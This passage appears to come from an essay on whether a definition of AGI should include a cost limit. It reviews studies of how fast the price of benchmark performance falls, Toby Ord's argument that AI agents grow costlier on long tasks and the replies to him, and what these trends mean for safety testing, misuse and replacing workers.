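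The best evidence on how long a cost clause would delay AGI is how fast the price of a given test score has fallen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running models on three tests by multiplying the number of tokens they used by token prices between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models with the best scores for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

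On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also analyzed models that anyone can download and run separately, since competition leaves little room for profit on these. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute a fall in cost of about 3-fold a year to better programs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts this figure at 3.22, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Across that interval, better programs alone would take 1.2 to 5.3 years to make an ability ten times cheaper.

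Over the same period, the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The two trends are compatible. For example, the cost of scoring 80 could fall from $1,000 this year to $100 next year, while a new model scores 95 for $5,000. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held fixed.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a larger September 2026 study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. They found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example. The cost of answering 81.25% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly fell from about $0.30 per question in January 2025 to $0.0004 in less than eighteen months.

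The price fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by 66% a quarter, and the decline had slowed to 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, those rates would cut the price by factors of about 75 and 5. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first developer to reach a new score can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, the cost of producing the ability may be falling more slowly than its price, as the Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out.

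### A slower price index

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall using a different measure, the change in price per token across the whole market for a given level of capability. Zhu estimated this by joining 21,024 list prices to a capability scale based on 4,605 test scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). Half the fall came in two months, when new models entered the market, and the price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

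Price per token also differs from the price of finished work, since a model with a lower price per token may use more tokens. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task but could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen. One version of the index rose 36% a year, another rose 120% and a third fell 38%, and the intervals for all three included no change. The main difficulty was that Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to earlier months. Zhu withdrew a per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper.

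This doesn't refute Emberson and Roodman. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest for some score in their study, and Zhu acknowledges that the data cannot test the study's result. The cheapest machine with the necessary ability is also the one that matters for a cost clause, because one machine below the limit is enough to satisfy it. The faster estimates are therefore more relevant, though they come from tests that developers have a strong incentive to train for.

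The waiting time follows from the starting cost and the rate of decline:

years = log(starting cost / permitted cost) / log(yearly factor)

| Yearly fall in cost | From 10 times the wage to 5 times | From 10 times to equal | From 1,000 times to equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Zhu, per token) | 16 months | 4.5 years | 13.5 years |
| 5-fold | 5 months | 17 months | 4.3 years |
| 10-fold | 4 months | 12 months | 3.0 years |
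| 13-fold | 3 months | 11 months | 2.7 years |

The table assumes that wages stay the same and that the cost of having a machine do whole jobs falls as fast as the cost of having it answer test questions. Nobody has shown the second assumption to be true. If both assumptions hold, the Forecasting Research Institute's clause would delay recognition of the machine in the example by less than half a year. The delay would be long only if the machine were extremely expensive at first or prices fell much more slowly.

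### Ord's worry about the newest abilities

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that forecasters were overlooking this starting cost. Many of them rely on METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The horizon had been growing exponentially, but METR let models use a great deal of computation to find their best performance.

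Ord divided the cost of a task by the number of hours a person would need for it. He read these hourly costs from a METR chart that showed how each model's horizon grew with spending. At first, task length grew faster than spending. Beyond a point Ord calls the sweet spot, each further increase in length cost more than the last.

| | Hourly cost at its lowest | Hourly cost on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
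| Human software engineer | $120 | about $120 |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13, near the limit of its ability |
| GPT-5 | not given | $120, on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350, on 1.5-hour tasks |

A model can be far cheaper than a person on short tasks but more expensive on the longest tasks it can manage. Ord compares performance on those longest tasks to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not practical. He concludes that there is "moderate evidence" of rising hourly costs and that practical use will lag increasingly behind the time-horizon trend.

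He acknowledged that the chart included few models and that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, which might have been several times cheaper. The models also failed half the time at these task lengths, which makes the comparison less favourable to them. At $350 an hour, o3 costs 2.9 times as much as the engineer. If each failure means paying for another attempt, the average cost of a success is 5.8 times the engineer's. A judge applying a limit of five times the engineer's cost would have to decide whether to count failed attempts.

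### Epoch AI's answer

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to a related argument by Ord that reinforcement learning helps a model mainly by enabling it to make good use of longer outputs. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but every long output costs money to generate, so Ord expected the cost burden to last.

Epoch AI accepts that new abilities can be expensive but disputes that they stay expensive. Developers can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, train models to reason more briefly, and run them on better chips. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, reaching about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about 3 in eight months, equivalent to a factor of 5 a year. If an AI could first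 build a copy of a complicated web interface for $50,000, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the price to $500 after two years.

The reply also has weaknesses, which Epoch AI acknowledges. Some abilities may need a model of a certain size, however well developers train it. Small models that imitate large ones seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of dependable work may be falling more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

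Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes another objection to Ord. Longer jobs cost more whoever does them, so a higher bill is a problem only if it rises as a fraction of what a person would charge. Ord's hourly measure already allows for this, and he found the fraction did rise. But his lowest figures were all well below the engineer's rate, so his evidence that machines are expensive comes mostly from models working near the limit of their ability.

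Both sides can be right, because Ord is mainly concerned with the newest abilities and Epoch AI with what happens to each ability afterwards. Suppose the cost of each ability falls tenfold a year, but each year's new abilities start at three times the previous year's multiple of the human wage. Each year's new abilities would then take about six months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. Affordable machines would keep improving, but at only two thirds the pace of the most capable ones. A forecast of widespread use that relied on the time horizon alone would therefore be wrong by more each year.

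AGI is a single milestone, so if a goal for AGI limits cost, the only starting price that matters is the price when AGI is first reached. Ord's argument is a reason to expect that price to be high, and Epoch AI's is a reason to expect it to fall within the limit fairly soon.

### When the price should count

A discovery needs to be made only once, so a high cost can be worth paying. GPT-6 Astra's most expensive solution to one of Erdős's problems cost $1,384, and mathematicians don't need to pay for it again. A machine that designed a new medicine at ten times a chemist's wage would be well worth the money if no chemist could have designed it.

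*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends basing policy on whether systems have particular dangerous abilities, such as sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research, rather than on whether they have passed a vague threshold for AGI. A government might pay ten times an expert's wage for a successful cyberattack, since an attack may need to succeed only once. A definition of AGI that excluded the system because of its price would not reduce the harm.

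Price affects who can do harm. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if deployed systems come to need much more computation, open-weight models will matter somewhat less. Anyone can download these models for free, but they still have to pay to run them. If costs keep falling, though, a high price protects only temporarily. If costs fell tenfold each year, an attack that costs $100,000 to plan now would cost $1,000 in two years.

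Safety testers should therefore be willing to spend more than an ordinary user would. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that reasoning models do better on many tasks when more money is spent running them, and that the price of a given level of performance then falls quickly. An expensive test today can show what many people will be able to afford later. Testers should record the cost because it helps show how soon that might happen, but they should not mark down the result because of it.

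Replacing workers depends much more directly on price. If 1,000 employees each cost a company $100,000 a year, it spends $100 million a year on them. Machines that cost ten times as much would raise that to $1 billion, and few companies could justify that for ordinary work, however good the results. They would use the machines only for the few jobs where better work is worth the extra money.

Speed can change that calculation. A company might pay ten times the wage to finish a year's research in a week and start selling the product sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's clause doesn't account for this because it compares only the cost of the work. An employer would also consider the cost of checking the machine's answers and correcting its mistakes, which can make a cheap machine expensive to use.
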